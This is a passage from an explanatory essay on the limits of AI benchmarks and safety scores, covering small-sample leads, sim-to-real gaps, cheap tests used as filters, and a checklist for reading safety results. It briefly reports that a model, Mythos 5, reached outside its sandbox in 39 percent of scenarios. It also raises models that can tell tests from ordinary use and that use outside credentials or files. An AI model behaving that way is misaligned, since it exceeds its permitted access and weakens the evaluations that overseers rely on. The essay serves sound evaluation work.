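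The 17-point lead may also reflect Epoch's work more than work in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had 11 tasks. With so few tasks, a model can lead by 17 points on average if it wins three by about 60 points each and ties on the rest. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a larger test of 206 tasks from other fields, although it did badly at software engineering. The robots' ranking also changed when researchers replaced the ORCA crowd with a social-force crowd.

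Language models also show a gap between benchmark results and performance in real use. Their test results should carry over more easily than those of simulated robots, because evaluators can test them in the medium where people use them. A typed question is the same text whether it comes from a tester or a customer, and a programming agent can work on real code in a test, but a simulated robot receives exact coordinates that it would not have on a real street. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, whereas real work requires a model to gather context and exercise judgment.

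Epoch measured usefulness rather than safety, but if two models with nearly the same index can differ this much at work, two models with the same safety score could also behave quite differently once people use them.

### Cheap tests as filters

These problems are not a reason to give up imperfect benchmarks, which can show a broad trend even when they are a poor basis for letting a system work unsupervised. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

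A cheap test can also save a lot of expensive testing. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, 20 of them with a serious fault. The test rejects 16 of the faulty versions and, by mistake, eight of the sound ones. The developer now has 76 versions to examine by hand instead of 100, and the share with a fault has fallen from 20 percent to about 5. But four faulty versions remain, and running the same test again won't find them if it can't detect their kind of fault.

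A bad result on an easy test usually deserves more weight than a good one. CADRL, for example, had collisions even among pedestrians who made way for it. Similarly, Mythos 5 reached outside its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, which would be worrying even if the model had often suspected it was being tested.

### A checklist for reading a safety score

- **Shared assumptions:** Find out who or what wrote the questions, played the users and graded the answers. If a related model did any of this, look for a comparison with human judgments.
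- **Trivial baselines:** Ask what a program would score if it refused everything or answered at random, and what a model would score without safety training. For work that no trivial program can do, look for a human baseline.
- **Adaptation:** Ask whether the model, or the people who trained it, could tell the test from ordinary use, and whether anyone has published results from ordinary use.
- **Names:** Replace the name of the property with what the evaluators counted. "Used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios" is harder to mistake for "safe".
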